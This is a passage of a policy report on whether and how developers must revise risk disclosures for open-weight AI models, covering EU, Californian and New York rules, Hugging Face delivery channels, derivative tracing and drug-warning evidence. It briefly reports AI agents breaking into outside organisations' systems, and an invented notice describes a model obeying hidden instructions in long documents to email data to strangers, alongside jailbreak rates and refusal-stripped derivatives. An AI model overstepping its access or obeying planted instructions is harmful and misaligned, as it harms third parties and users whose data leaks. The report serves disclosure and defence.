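The list of signatories does not include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.AI or Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Meta announced that it would not sign because it considered the Code a restriction on innovation (Kroet, 2025). The developers of many of the most-used open-weight models have therefore not signed the Code.

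Companies that haven't signed the Code still have to obey the Act. According to guidance from the European Commission, they must show by other means that they comply, such as by comparing their measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information, including about changes they make to a model during its life. But the five grounds and the five business days come from the Code, so a company that hasn't signed can argue that some other schedule satisfies Article 55.

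### Enforcement since August 2, 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked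 more than 30 companies about copyright.

Some of these questions relate to updating. A developer that has to explain what it does with outside recommendations will find it awkward to say that it doesn't act on them. But Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, and said that the Commission hadn't written to every provider. Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

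The later requests that have become public concern agents that broke into other organisations' systems. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had written to the two companies about two incidents that summer, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One was the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

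None of these accounts identifies a request about the risks of an open-weight model. Such a request may exist, because the list of recipients is secret, and some of the copyright requests could well have gone to companies that publish weights. But there is still no public example of the AI Office asking a developer why it hadn't updated a report on a model people had already downloaded.

Besides asking questions, the Commission can evaluate models itself, order a company to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Open-weight models are the easiest to start with, because the AI Office wouldn't need to ask for access.

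### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models. It applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and by the estimates above it excludes gpt-oss-120b, the original R1 and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The section does not require developers to revise the report when someone finds a new risk in an unmodified model.

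Other provisions come close to a duty to update a released model's disclosures. Large developers must review their general safety framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. But the framework describes how the company handles risk across all its models, and the company can revise it without mentioning any particular model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of risks from their own internal use of frontier models, but these summaries have little to do with weights that other people are running.

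The third provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer publishes weights and reports that they can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and a year later outside researchers show that the weights can. If the developer repeats the old claim, it could be breaking the law. It's less clear whether leaving the old report on its website would be a violation, because the ban is on making a false statement, and there is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A prosecutor could argue that keeping the report online amounts to making the claim again, but the developer's reading of the text would be more natural.

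Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), so a deployer couldn't get one that way.

In findings reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that some models the law leaves out may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then. These are models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier, and they include many open-weight models.

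### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

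Publishing weights counts as deploying under this law, since the definition includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that released a large enough open-weight model in New York would therefore have to publish a report with it. The developer would not have to update the report as long as it didn't change the model.

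New York's incident deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, so the update is optional. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law creates no right for individuals to sue, so it adds none of the pressure from lawsuits that brand-name drug companies face, although it leaves individuals' rights under other laws intact.

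Large developers do have one duty to update when facts change. They must file a disclosure statement with New York State and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially. But the listed contents are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a developer would have to promptly report a new part-owner but not a new way to make its published model help with a cyberattack. The state office that runs the scheme can require the statement to include more, so it might be able to add information about risks.

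### Federal and Chinese rules

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he justified state action partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", the Future of Privacy Forum reported. Congress has since shown interest in open weights mainly because so many of them are Chinese. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee found that such models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations include finding out which models are running and sharing information about threats. Both would help warnings reach deployers, but the recommendations aren't binding.

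China's controls apply mainly at launch, which Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) calls a "release gate". Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before certain services open to the public. Providers must also correct illegal output when they discover it and report it to the authorities. DeepSeek can do that for its own chatbot, but the measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China, and it isn't obvious that they would require DeepSeek to revise a model card for people who run its weights elsewhere.

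### The trigger proposed in *Silent Updates*

Terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" leave a lot to the developer's judgment. Abraham and Bucknall found in their scorecard that companies document launches better than later changes. They propose replacing such terms with measurements, in a system of three triggers that each have their own consequence.

A capability trigger applies when a change moves a model's score on a set of benchmarks by more than a fixed amount, significantly alters how often it refuses dangerous requests, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The company must then evaluate the model again in full. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differ from its earlier answers by more than a set amount. The company must then update its documentation. A component trigger applies when the company changes something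 around the model, such as its hidden instructions, safety filter or tools. The company must log that change publicly within a fixed period.

The numbers they attach to these triggers are only illustrations, and they concede that companies could learn to do well on the chosen tests while their models drift in other ways. Still, a threshold is easier to enforce than the Code's "materially undermined" standard, because two regulators who run the same benchmark should get about the same result but could easily disagree about whether a justification has been undermined.

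The system doesn't currently work for published weights, because all three triggers depend on a change the company makes. The paper leaves extending it to published weights for future work. If OpenAI ran the drift test on gpt-oss every month for ten years, the weights would give the same answers each time, apart from random variation, and the trigger would never apply. The Code is better in this respect because new evidence is enough to require an update.

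The two approaches could be combined by measuring the gap between disclosed results and what people can now demonstrate. Suppose the safeguards are listed on a model card as stopping 95% of jailbreak attempts, and outside researchers develop a method that lowers this to 60%. The card is then wrong by 35 percentage points, although the weights haven't changed. A rule could require a revision whenever a reproducible result differs from a published one by more than, say, ten percentage points. Outsiders could check whether the rule had been met.

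Two of the original triggers would still be useful for open models. After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI changed the template that formats its conversations. A component trigger would have required OpenAI to log any such change where deployers could see it. The capability trigger would cover derivatives whose makers have removed the refusals, which EU law mostly does not. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A test of how often the model refuses would be a much better measure of the change, although a regulator would still have to find the person who uploaded the derivative.

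### The duties compared

Of the binding and voluntary rules below, only the Code's Model Report provisions call for revising a risk assessment when something new is learned about a model whose weights have not changed.

| Rule | Who must update | Trigger | How fast | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53, with the Code's Transparency Measure 1.1 | Providers of general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk | The documented information changes | No fixed deadline | AI Office on request; companies building on the model |
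| Code, Measure 7.6, main rule | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Reasonable grounds to believe the safety justification is materially undermined | "Reasonable" time, then five business days after approval | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Code, Measure 7.6, six-month rule | The same signatories, for their most capable models | Six months pass and no exception applies | Every six months | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
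| Code, Measure 9.3 | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | A serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and national authorities |
| SB 53, transparency report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | The public |
| SB 53, incident report | The same developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | State authorities |
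| RAISE Act, transparency report (from January 2027) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | The public |
| RAISE Act, incident report (from January 2027) | The same developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | State authorities |
| Abraham and Bucknall's proposal | Companies that run models for others | A measured change in capability or behaviour, or a changed component | A fixed period for component changes | Regulators and the public |

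## How a revised disclosure is written and delivered

A duty to revise a risk disclosure helps deployers only if the revision reaches them and is clear enough to act on. Drug labels and software security advisories are good examples of how to write one. Delivery is harder, because editing a model card changes only one web page, and the people at risk may be running copies they downloaded a year ago under another name.

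### What a revision needs

Chae and colleagues designed a "safety card" for open-weight models to replace the vague disclaimers they found in existing cards. The developer reports how often the model refused direct harmful requests, reworded ones, and ones disguised as role-play. The developer also reports which kind of jailbreak worked best, how much effort it took to get past the safeguards, and what has not been tested. The card also lists the models that supplied training data or feedback, because a new model can pick up their tendencies and blind spots.

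The card covers one specific release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model is supposed to update or replace the card and mark which parts still apply.

Chae and colleagues meant the card to describe a model at the time of release. Its last lines give the card's version, the date of the last update, the next planned review and a contact for safety concerns. Readers can therefore see that something has changed, but not what it was. A US drug label provides this information in a list of recent major changes at the top. Drug companies can remove an entry after a year, but a model developer should keep every entry, because someone may start using the weights when they are already two years old.

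A typical security advisory gives the flaw a permanent identifier, lists the affected versions, rates the severity and names the version that fixes it, so a system administrator can decide within a minute whether it matters to them. For model weights, the best identifier is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. An exact copy of the file has the same hash even if its new owner renames it, whereas a commit ID identifies a version within only one repository.

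A revision for an open-weight model should identify the affected weights and state what the developer knows about derivatives. It should describe the finding and the evidence for it, and rate its severity separately for different uses, since a weakness that is harmless in a summarising tool may be serious in an assistant that can send email. Deployers also need to know what to do now and whether a safer model exists. The revision should include a date and a record of the text it replaces.

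### A worked example

The revision below is invented, and so are the model, its developer and all the figures.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title and date | Notice 3: Larkhill-30B can leak data when it reads long documents. August 14, 2026 |
| Affected weights | Both releases of Larkhill-30B, from March 3 and April 9, 2026 (file hashes attached), and Larkhill's own 8-bit and 4-bit versions |
| Derivatives | Larkhill tested 12 popular fine-tuned versions and found the problem in 11. Assume that other versions have it unless you have tested them. |
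| Finding | If a document of more than about 40,000 words contains hidden instructions, the model may follow them, for example by emailing the document to a stranger. |
| Evidence | The model followed hidden instructions in 312 of 1,000 test runs with long documents and in 21 of 1,000 with short ones. Outside researchers reported the problem on June 30. Larkhill reproduced it on July 6. |
| Severity | High if the model can send messages or open web pages. Low if it can only return text to the person who supplied the document. |
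| What to do | Have a person approve every outgoing message. If that is impractical, split documents into parts of less than 10,000 words, which cut the rate to 3% in tests. Telling the model to ignore hidden instructions did not help. |
| Safer alternative | Larkhill-30B v2 followed hidden instructions in 14 of 1,000 runs with long documents. |
| Details withheld | The wording of the hidden instructions, until November 14, 2026 |
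| Text replaced | Section 5 of the model card used to read: "The model reliably ignores instructions inside documents." |
| Passing it on | If you distribute a derivative, link to this notice or publish tests showing that it does not apply. |

The counts let deployers check their own systems. A result of 312 in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of roughly 28% to 34%. A deployer who repeats the test and gets 30% has the same problem, and one who gets 2% after adding a filter has good evidence that the filter works. A warning that the model "may follow hidden instructions" would also have been true, but much less useful, because deployers could not have compared their own results with it.

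This example is an easy case because deployers can protect themselves without any change to the weights. Publishing other weaknesses is harder to justify when deployers can do less about them.

### Weaknesses that nobody can repair

Software companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have a fix. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the person who found the flaw tells the company privately, the company prepares a fix, and both sides publish once users can install it. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles such reports, normally allows 45 days before it publishes.

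A fix for an open-weight model may never reach some copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes how OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after the flattery problem. With open weights, however, Tse and colleagues point out that better versions help only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. Some copies will keep the weakness for as long as anyone runs them, so there is no date after which publishing the weakness becomes harmless.

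Whether publication does more good than harm depends partly on how many deployers respond. Suppose attackers exploit a weakness at a rate *a* per vulnerable deployment before publication and at a rate *a′* afterwards, and a fraction *f* of deployers protect themselves completely once they know. Total harm is then proportional to *a* without publication and to (1 − *f*)*a′* with it. Publication reduces harm only if

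*a′*/*a* < 1/(1 − *f*).

If 20% of deployers respond, publication increases harm once it raises the rate of attack by more than 25%. If 80% respond, it reduces harm as long as attacks increase less than fivefold. This crude calculation treats all deployers as equally exposed, but it shows why delivery matters to the decision to publish, because a developer who can reach most deployers can safely reveal more.

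Deployers cannot stop attackers who run their own copies of a model. If someone discovers a cheap way to retrain a model to help with biological weapons, a bank's output filter is irrelevant, and *f* is effectively zero. Governments and companies that sell synthetic DNA may still need to know about the danger. In that case, the developer should publish the conclusion but share the method only with people who can use it to test defences. Wallace and colleagues did something close to this with their worst-case version of gpt-oss.

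Delaying public disclosure still helps with weaknesses like the one in the Larkhill example, because it gives the developer time to test workarounds and inference hosts time to install filters before attackers learn of the problem. The developer can tell a dozen hosts in confidence, but word would get out if it told thousands of deployers. A sensible delay is therefore the few weeks that the hosts need.

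Waiting to disclose a flaw has little point if the finder has already made it public. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Recipients of these reports said they badly need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only the forms from CERT and Google included that question. Many jailbreaks first appear on social media, in part because even experienced researchers struggle to find where to report them.

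A developer can also publish a weakness but withhold the details, as Larkhill did with the wording of the hidden instructions. Deployers then can't easily test their own derivatives, and attackers still get a hint that they can follow up on their own copies, with nobody watching. Withholding the details probably delays attackers by weeks or months. The developer can help deployers by publishing a harmless version of the test, with hidden instructions that merely tell the model to add an odd word to its summary.

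Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that sends one report to several recipients. They warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no reports by default, and the person reporting chooses who gets a copy. The risk would be greater for any archive of withheld details about open-weight models, because its contents would stay useful to attackers for years.

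### What the hub can show and send

The simplest way to publish a revision is to edit the model card on Hugging Face, but only people who open the page will see it. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes two features that make a change more visible to these visitors. The "new_version" field puts a link on an older model's page to a newer model, or to the latest one if the newer model has itself been superseded. This could direct people to a safer alternative, but the link does not give a reason for switching. The "not-for-all-audiences" tag makes visitors click through a message before they can read the card. The guide describes no similar tag for a newly discovered risk, and tags that authors invent themselves appear only as labels at the top of the page.

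Users can ask for emails by "watching" a developer. Hugging Face's *Notifications* says watchers are notified of new discussions, comments and pull requests (proposed changes that somebody accepts or rejects), but it doesn't mention direct edits. In *Is that possible?*, a forum thread started by JoonSumisu, another user complained that watchers get no notice of uploads or changes unless they are made through a pull request.

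The way a developer saves a revision can therefore determine whether anyone hears about it. If OpenAI edited the gpt-oss card directly, people watching the model would get no email. They would get one if OpenAI proposed the same edit as a pull request or announced it in a discussion on the model's page. Both options are free, but they reach only people who chose to watch the model, and the warning would be mixed in with routine discussion.

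In *RSS support for repo/model commits*, another user, artamehr, asked Hugging Face in 2025 for a feed of changes to each model, like the one on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone replied that the most useful existing option was webhooks, which are automatic messages from one computer to another when something happens. Hugging Face's *Webhooks* explains that users can set one up for any repository, including other people's. When a file changes, Hugging Face sends the user's server the codes of the old and new commits, which the server can use to fetch both versions of the card and compare them.

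A bank with a competent engineer could set this up in an afternoon. The main problem would be irrelevant messages, since every correction to a template or settings file would also trigger one. Developers could solve this with a naming convention, without any change by Hugging Face. Webhooks also report new version tags, so a developer could attach a tag beginning with "risk" to each revision of its risk disclosure, and deployers could ignore all other messages.

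### Access gates and mailing lists

A developer can collect users' contact details by gating the weights. On Hugging Face, users must share their username and email address with a gated model's author before they can download the files (Hugging Face, *Gated models*). Meta gates its Llama models, requiring users to fill in their details and accept the licence, and its review can take a few days (Meta, *Hugging Face*).

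According to Hugging Face's guide, dataset authors can download a list of everyone who asked for access to a gated dataset, with names, email addresses and dates. A similar list for a model would be the closest thing open-weight developers have to a drug company's list of doctors. A developer could use it to email a revision to everyone who had obtained the weights through the model's page.

The list would have gaps. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so the address linked to a company's main model may belong to an engineer who has left. People who got the weights from a colleague, or from an ungated copy on another page, would not be on the list. Gating also discourages some legitimate users, who may prefer an equally good model they can download anonymously. A developer could instead offer an optional mailing list for risk revisions, but it would reach only the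 deployers who were already paying attention.

Chae and colleagues suggest requiring people to acknowledge a model's safety disclosures before they download it. Every new user would then be shown the model card at least once. This step wouldn't alert them to risks discovered after the download unless the developer also kept their email addresses to send updates.

### Automated downloads and copies

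Many downloads involve no web page. According to JFrog's *How to download private/gated models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories*, a person must request access to a gated model in a browser, but scripts can then fetch the files using a stored password called a token. JFrog's software also lets a business fetch models through its own internal repository, so its engineers may never visit the hub. Hugging Face describes ready-made server packages, offered to customers of the computer maker Dell, that download a model's weights whenever they start, so a server can restart many times after a disclosure is revised without anyone seeing the new version.

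Companies that follow good security practice can be the hardest to reach with a revised model card. They pin their software to one exact commit of the model so that nobody can swap in different weights. If they also stored the model card from that commit, their engineers will keep reading the old card.

The software that loads models could close much of this gap. Each time it downloaded or started a model, it could check for a revised disclosure and write a one-line notice in the server's log. The JavaScript package manager npm already prints a similar message when a programmer installs a package that its author has marked as outdated. The notice still wouldn't reach servers without an internet connection, and privacy-minded users might object to software that contacts the hub every time they run a model.

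Copies and derivatives create longer chains. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 147 models in five generations. IBM's original had eighteen direct derivatives, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. If each publisher relied on the one before, a new warning from IBM would have to pass through three other publishers' pages to reach the last generation, and it would stop at any publisher who didn't pass it on.

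Hugging Face already has much of the information needed to skip those steps. It advises people who upload quantized versions to name the original model in the "base_model" field. The derivative's page then links to the original, and anyone can list the derivatives of a given model. The link currently shows only where a model came from, but Hugging Face could also use it to display the original developer's revisions on every linked page, with a note that the derivative may behave differently. The revisions would then appear on thousands of pages without any work by their owners.

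Some owners would object to a warning they had not written, and some warnings would be wrong for their models. An owner who had tested the derivative could respond with the results. Chae and colleagues propose related tools as future work, including digitally signed model cards and hub software that passes information on to derivatives. These tools are meant to keep safety disclosures from becoming detached from the models they describe.

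### Hosts and finished products

Inference hosts are the easiest parties to reach because there are few of them, they can be identified and contacted, and they know which customers use which model. A host that receives a revision can install a filter for all its customers at once and email those affected. But customers usually see the host's own description of a model, and they won't see the revision there if the host doesn't update it. A deployer that rents a model should therefore ask for a contract that requires the host to forward revisions.

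Notices are most easily lost when somebody builds a model into an application. No study has measured this for risk warnings, but two have measured it for licence terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. Some models have special AI licences that forbid uses such as surveillance. In chains where every licence was known, only 4.2% of the steps from such a model to an application kept that type of licence. Of the 321 applications built on the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 dropped it.

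These figures may overstate the loss, because the study compared only licence labels. A programmer who put an ordinary licence on the application but explained StarCoder's restrictions in the instructions would still count as having dropped them.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether applications preserve the copyright notices of the models they use. Common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a model provided they keep its copyright notice. Even when a model came with the full licence text and a proper notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved the notice. Only about 130 of the 4,077 models examined (3.2%) supplied both, so the result may depend heavily on a few popular ones.

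Without automation, risk revisions would probably do worse than copyright notices. A copyright notice is already there when the programmer copies the model, never changes, and is legally required, while a revision appears later and most licences don't mention it. However, programmers may care more about a warning that affects their own product than about a copyright line.

Chae and colleagues propose altering the Apache licence so that the model card replaces the copyright notice, which would legally require people who redistribute the model to keep the card. The 5.75% figure suggests that many would ignore this. Those who complied would keep a copy that went out of date at the next revision. It would be better to require a permanent link to the developer's list of revisions. A link is shorter than a card and leads to the current list, although it would stop working if the developer closed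 its website.

End users who can't tell which model a product uses depend on the deployer to protect them. The deployer can do this without publicly naming the model, as long as someone at the company has a record of which one it uses.

### Letters, recalls and vulnerability feeds

Other industries send warnings to people who have not asked for them. Drug companies write to doctors about serious new hazards, and US regulations require the envelope to have the words "important drug warning" in large capitals inside a red rectangle. Doctors need a licence to practise, so a company can find out who they are and where they work. This makes the letter fairly easy to deliver, though doctors may not act on it.

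Carmakers can also write to their customers directly, because US states register vehicles and their owners. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that owners brought in about 65% of recalled vehicles for repair on average in recalls from 2000 to 2008. Makers of toys and kitchen appliances seldom know who bought their products. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission said in 2017 that only about 6% of recalled products in consumers' hands were returned, repaired or otherwise dealt with.

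Contact details explain only part of the gap between 65% and 6%. A car is worth repairing, while many people who hear that a cheap toaster is dangerous will throw it away, which isn't counted as a response. Completion rates also combine three of the steps in a warning: reaching people, getting them to read it, and getting them to act. Still, an ungated open-weight model resembles the toaster, because its developer has no list of owners and has to hope that they see an announcement.

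Warnings about software flaws can reach users without the sender having a list of them or learning who received the warning. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, an organisation gives it a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and databases list the affected versions in machine-readable form. A company's own software checks these entries against the company's installed programs and raises an alert when one matches.

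AI models could use the same arrangement, and parts of it exist. FLARE-AI produces machine-readable reports and is compatible with CVE. When a report names a model, it adds the relevant developers, security teams and incident databases to the suggested recipients. This helps whoever finds a flaw inform the developer, but a revised disclosure has to get from the developer to deployers. Longpre and colleagues say that flaws that spread through fine-tuning are a subject for future work.

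*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that route reports by subject. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to all reports tagged "Llama 3.3". Nothing would prevent a bank that runs Llama 3.3 from subscribing too, so the centres could serve deployers as well as developers.

Both ideas depend on identifying the exact model version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, but most reporting forms have a standard field only for the model's name. A feed built from such reports would alert everyone running Llama 3.3, including people whose version didn't have the problem, and they would soon learn to ignore it.

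Model weaknesses are also hard to record in a system designed for software, because a given version of a program normally either contains a flaw or doesn't, while a model's failure rate can vary with how it is used. Larkhill-30B follows hidden instructions 31% of the time with long documents and 2% with short ones, and a derivative might do so 12% of the time. A useful feed would need to include the test and the measured rate, so that deployers could decide what rate was too high for them.

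### Tracing a notice to derivatives

A feed can alert users of a derivative model only if someone knows which model it was derived from. Several methods can identify the original model, and each fails in different circumstances.

| Method | How it identifies a model | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Matches the exact contents of the weight files | Any change to the weights, including quantization |
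| Declared family tree | The uploader names the original model | The uploader leaves the field blank or fills it in wrongly |
| Comparison of weights | Related models have similar numbers | Merged models, private models, and very large searches |
| Fingerprint or watermark | The developer hides a recognisable pattern in the weights or the model's behaviour | Further training or deliberate removal |
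| Component list | The deployer records which models a product contains | The deployer keeps no list, or copies an error from the hub |

Hashes are almost perfectly reliable for identifying exact copies of a model's files, but they can't identify modified ones. They would identify a re-upload under a new name and let a company check the files on its own servers in minutes. A developer that publishes its own quantized versions can also list their hashes, to cover some of the most popular derivatives.

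Declared family trees also cover fine-tuned and merged models, and they are the only method that already works across a whole hub. Laufer and colleagues used these declarations to map Hugging Face. Most of the gaps probably come from honest mistakes and blank fields, but people who upload a model with its safeguards removed may have a reason to hide its origin. Users of that model would then miss the warnings, though some chose it because it lacked safeguards and would not have acted on them.

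Comparing weights can reveal an undeclared parent, but even a very accurate test would produce many false matches across a whole hub. Suppose 5,000 of the 2.3 million models on Hugging Face derive from Larkhill-30B, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 4,500 real derivatives and about 23,000 unrelated models, so only about one notice in six would concern a real derivative. For 95% of the notices to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one unrelated model in 10,000. It is more practical to limit the search to models of the same size and design, or to treat a match as a reason to ask the uploader.

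A fingerprint can work without access to the weights. The developer trains the model to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret prompt, and anyone who knows the prompt can type it into a product's chat window to check whether the product uses that model. This makes fingerprints the one method that outsiders could use on products that don't name their model. However, the product's filters might block the prompt, and a developer who publishes it so that others can check also shows people what to remove. Tse and colleagues conclude that methods for tracing a model's origin can be defeated with some effort. These methods are therefore better suited to finding deployers who have lost track of their model than those who are hiding it.

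Component lists could let organizations that use a model find revised disclosures themselves. Software companies already keep lists, called software bills of materials, of the outside code in their products, and use them to look up new flaws. Two of the main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI that can record models, datasets and how they are related. If a bank's list included the hash of its model and the name of the original model, a computer could match it to a revision within minutes of publication, without the bank having to tell anyone what it was running.

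These lists depend on information that is often missing. *Don't Trust the Label* found no tool that automatically traces a licence from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on GitHub. Ordinary software declares its components in standard files, but an application may refer to a model only in a line of code.

Companies can search for those lines. The *Permissive-Washing* study looked for applications that used particular models by searching GitHub for the models' full names, then checking whether the code loaded one. Of 194,674 projects with a matching Python file, 167,959 (86%) loaded one of the models. A company could run the same search on its own code to make a first draft of its component list. The search would miss models that staff had renamed and models inside a supplier's product, for which the company would need the supplier's list.

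## What drug safety warnings have changed in practice

A warning can reach the right people and still change little. In the broadest controlled study, prescriptions for a drug fell by about 6% on average after a warning. In other studies, prescriptions fell by more than half for some drugs and not at all for others. Researchers can measure these changes because pharmacies, insurers and doctors' computer systems record prescriptions, but nobody has such records for downloaded AI models.

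### How researchers measure the effect

Comparing average prescriptions before and after a warning can mislead, because use of the drug may already have been rising or falling. The better studies use an interrupted time series, in which researchers fit a line to the drug's use before the warning, project it forward, and compare the projection with what doctors then prescribed.

Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, applied this to people with dementia in 87 Scottish general practices. Doctors were giving more and more of these patients antipsychotics, which can reduce agitation but raise the risk of stroke. In March 2004 the UK regulator wrote to all prescribers about two of the drugs. The model has this form:

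share of patients on an antipsychotic = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D

Here t counts the quarters since early 2001, T is the first quarter after the letter, and D is 0 before the letter and 1 afterwards. The share started at 13.9% (β₀) and rose by 0.61 percentage points a quarter before the letter (β₁). After the letter, the share immediately dropped by 5.94 points (β₂), and its trend slowed by 0.54 points a quarter (β₃).

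If the old trend had continued, about 23.7% of the patients would have been on an antipsychotic a year after the letter (t = 16, T = 13). The modelled share was about 16.1%, roughly a third lower (23.7 − 5.9 − 3 × 0.54). A simple before-and-after comparison would have hidden most of this difference, because prescribing had been rising for years.

A comparison group strengthens the design. It can be a similar drug without a warning, or the same drug in a country that didn't issue one. If use falls 8% below the projection in the country with the warning and 2% below it in the other country, researchers attribute the six-point difference to the warning.

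Even when studies project earlier trends forward or use a comparison drug, they can't separate the warning's effect from that of news coverage or a new guideline that appeared at the same time. People also tend to learn of a risk before the official warning. Canadian use of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, peaked in May 2007 and had dropped substantially by October, a month before the official warning. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* therefore leaves open whether the warning had any further effect. A straight-line projection can also be wrong, especially for a new drug whose use is climbing steeply or an old one that hardly anyone still takes. A comparison drug will exaggerate the effect if patients switch to it.

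Studies that ignore trends from before a warning are even less reliable. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* says that they may overestimate the warning's effect, and that better-designed studies tend to report smaller or more mixed effects.

### The average effect

In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues published the first large review of FDA warnings. It covered 49 studies from 1990 to 2010, according to Gaffney's *Study* (2012). Some warnings had a strong and immediate effect, but many had a delayed effect or none. The early research was narrow. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice* covered 50 articles, 33 of which dealt with three drugs or drug groups. None of the 50 could rule out other causes.

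Two later studies estimated the average effect of warnings. Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, collected published studies of UK warnings and reanalysed their data with one method. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, started from the warnings rather than from published studies. They screened 128 warnings, selected 24 by fixed rules, and compared drug use after each one with use in a country or period without a warning.

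| Study | Type of action | Average change in use within a year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherburn and colleagues | Drug withdrawn from sale | −78% | −96% to −60% |
| Weatherburn and colleagues | Approved uses restricted or changed | −34% | −55% to −12% |
| Weatherburn and colleagues | Doctors told to "be aware" of a risk | −11% | −15% to −8% |
| Morrow and colleagues | All 20 warnings without advice on dose | −6% | −11% to −1% |
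| Morrow and colleagues | The five of these with explicit prescribing advice | −11% | −17% to −5% |
| Morrow and colleagues | The other 15 | −4% | −11% to +2% |

Morrow and colleagues probably give the better estimate of an ordinary warning's effect. Researchers are more likely to study and publish on warnings that attracted attention, and 26 of the 40 studies that Weatherburn and colleagues found covered only four classes of medicine. Morrow and colleagues covered 19 classes. They also excluded any warning issued close to another intervention, so their average leaves out long campaigns, which may well achieve more.

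The effect varied widely between drugs. After adjustment for the comparison group, use fell by more than 10% for five of the 20 drugs and by less than 5%, or not at all, for 12. If a model card is edited to describe a new weakness but gives deployers no instructions, it most resembles a "be aware" message, and both studies suggest that such messages have a small effect.

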